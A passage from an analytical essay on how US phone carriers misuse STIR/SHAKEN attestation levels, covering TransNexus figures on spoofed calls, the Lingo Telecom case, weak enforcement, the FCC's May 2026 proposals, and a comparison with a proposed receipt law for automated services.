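But A is by far the most common level, so it still appears on many robocalls. Out of every 10,000 calls, the table implies about 57 robocalls with an A, 32 with a B and 70 with a C. An A was therefore on about 36% of the robocalls that had a level. (The three levels add up to 48% of calls, not 54.3%, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference.)

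Robocall rates are only an indirect test, because some robocalls deserve an A, such as a pharmacy's automated reminder from its own number. Spoofed calls are a better test, because an A amounts to a claim that the number is genuine. TNS reported that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls in its data for the first half of 2026 had an A. It didn't say in its announcement how many calls it counted or how it confirmed they were spoofed. The figure also doesn't mean that 17% of calls with an A were spoofed, which would be a much more serious failure.

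An American Bankers Association study cited by the FCC examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B, which is a higher rate, but the test is looser. The sample included only calls already known to be illegal that impersonated well-known organizations, so it can't show how reliable signatures are in general.

Carriers have the least excuse for giving an A to calls from invalid numbers, such as those that no carrier has assigned to anyone. No customer can have a right to such a number, and a carrier can check for many of them automatically. Yet in the first half of 2025, TNS found that certain large carriers gave an A to around 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, and smaller carriers gave one to 57% of theirs. TNS now puts the figure at roughly 1.6%, but it may have measured something different.

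In its second triennial report on STIR/SHAKEN, in 2025, the FCC acknowledged the problem of improper attestations and noted that carriers feed attestation levels into the software that decides which calls to block or label, so a wrong level can lead to a wrong decision. The FCC had asked the industry for comments before writing the report. Eight of the companies and groups that replied said older networks were undermining the system, and five complained of improper A levels, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. These replies show that the problem is well known in the industry, but they don't measure it.

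### Vouching for a customer who pays

In the best-known case, the carrier Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed calls that played an AI-generated fake of President Biden's voice. Lingo had not checked whether its customer had a right to the number. It relied on the customer's general assurance that it would use only numbers it had a right to.

Lingo's customer, not the people receiving the calls, was paying it to place them. A carrier that checks carefully may lose a customer to a less careful rival, while a false A harms strangers. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that carriers are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Numeracle would benefit from stricter checks, but the FCC also believes that some carriers avoid even basic checks because they want the revenue.

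Under the industry standard, each carrier decides for itself what counts as a legitimate right to use a number, and the main restraint is the risk to its reputation. The ten carriers with the highest robocall rates in TransNexus's July data gave an A, the strongest level, to 98.6% of the calls they signed. Carriers have a reason to claim the strongest level, because it makes a call look more trustworthy and is no harder to claim than the weakest. With DMARC, the incentive was the opposite, and most new adopters chose the weakest setting because a strict one could block their own mail.

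The FCC attributes improper attestations primarily to vague rules, but a few lines later says the main driver is the presence of dishonest carriers. Clearer rules would help with the first cause but not much with the second. The figures for large carriers suggest that both causes contribute, since it's hard to believe that those companies set out to help scammers.

Enforcement has been weak. The governance authority (STI-GA) told the FCC that it had never permanently revoked a carrier's token on its own initiative, except for unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It had acted when the FCC penalised a carrier, and it had persuaded some others to correct their behaviour. Many carriers gained or lost the right to sign in 2025, but STI-GA (2026) attributes this to FCC enforcement and other orders. As far as the FCC knows, the authority has never suspended or removed a company that issues certificates.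 The carriers fund the authority that is supposed to discipline them. By contrast, browser makers didn't depend on Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, for money, and they stopped trusting it.

### What the FCC proposed in May 2026

The FCC's proposals have three parts.

- **Attestation standards.** A carrier could give an A if it had assigned the number to the customer itself. For a number from another company, it could rely on a delegate certificate, a credential from that company showing who may use the number. A general promise like the one Lingo accepted would not be enough. Carriers could not sell higher levels or deliberately give a wrong one.
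- **Upstream checks.** Before accepting calls from another carrier, a company would have to find out who owns it, verify its details and check its record with regulators. It would then have to monitor the calls and cut the carrier off if they appeared to be illegal.
- **Loopholes.** Carriers could not deliberately use an older network to strip a signature when a modern route was available. They would have to block unsigned calls that reached them directly over modern networks, except emergency calls. Resellers would have to choose the level for their own customers' calls.

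The proposed penalties start at $1,000 per call for an improper attestation and $2,500 per call for failing to make the upstream checks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. At $1,000 per call, Lingo's calls would have led to a starting penalty of almost $4 million.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a carrier makes $50,000 a year from a customer who would leave if its calls weren't signed with an A. If investigators could prove 2,000 false attestations, the penalty would start at $2 million, and lying would lose money on average once the yearly chance of getting caught exceeded 2.5%. The penalty deters the carrier only if it has $2 million and stays in business. A small company can close and reopen under another name, so the upstream checks the FCC wants may matter more than the fines, because they would make every other carrier legally responsible for refusing that company.

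The FCC itself raises a weakness in the plan. If carriers must block unsigned calls on modern networks but not calls from older ones, dishonest companies may move all their calls to older networks. The upstream checks are supposed to detect this, but they depend on carriers investigating companies that bring them business.

The FCC doesn't appear to have adopted these proposals by early December 2026. On 19 November it voted to bar several Chinese telecom companies from direct access to US phone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). The ban may keep some suspect companies out, but it doesn't change how carriers choose between A, B and C.

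### What a false attestation still reveals

Defenders of STIR/SHAKEN argue that critics pay too much attention to attestation levels. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* points out that the standard was also meant to identify the company that put a call on the network, so that the company can't later deny it, and to let others judge its reputation over time. Many of the suspected illegal calls that investigators traced had signatures that nobody should have trusted, but they still identified the signer.

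Signatures make illegal calls easier to trace. Without one, investigators generally have to start with the person who received the call and ask each carrier in turn who passed it on, and a carrier that doesn't answer can stop the search. With a signature, they can start with the signer. ZipDX, a company that analyses illegal calls, told the FCC that the originating carrier had signed the call in about 65% of traces. It also found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. A false A attestation therefore helps to build a case against the carrier that gave it, as it did with Lingo.

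But someone has to act on the evidence. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, told the FCC that repeated traces had identified a company called SK Teleco as a source of scam calls. The carriers that received those calls were told each time, but they kept accepting SK Teleco's traffic.

### Would services do the same with receipts?

A law on receipts would probably run into some, but not all, of these problems. An A is a judgement about someone else that the traveller's carrier can't easily test, whereas a Sello receipt records what the service itself received and sent. The airline doesn't have to vouch for the agent, and its software can calculate the hashes without anyone making a decision. The airline could still sign the hash of an altered request, but it would have to plan the deception before any dispute arose.

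The two cases also differ in who pays the signer. With a spoofed call, the person who pays the carrier wants a false signature, and a stranger relies on it. With the Oslo ticket, the traveller both pays the airline and relies on the receipt. The airline may want to protect itself, but no paying customer is asking it to lie.

The background-check example is closer to the telephone case. The employer pays for the check, but the rejected applicant needs the evidence. If the employer's agent searched for the wrong person, the employer might prefer a company that kept vague records or was slow to send receipts. The storage company in the earlier example would have a similar conflict if the operator held the account and brought it hundreds of clients, because the company could lose all that business by sending a receipt directly to the architecture firm. In both cases I expect missing receipts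 to be a bigger problem than false ones, since a company can blame a missing receipt on a technical fault.

The risk of false receipts would grow if the law also required services to state who was behind a call or whether a person had approved it. A service would know these things only if it had checked, and an inspector who saw "yes" could not tell whether the service had checked. It would be safer to require the underlying evidence, such as the operator's signature on the request or the approval record from a separate server. The FCC's delegate certificates apply the same principle by replacing the carrier's own claim with a credential from the company that assigned the number.
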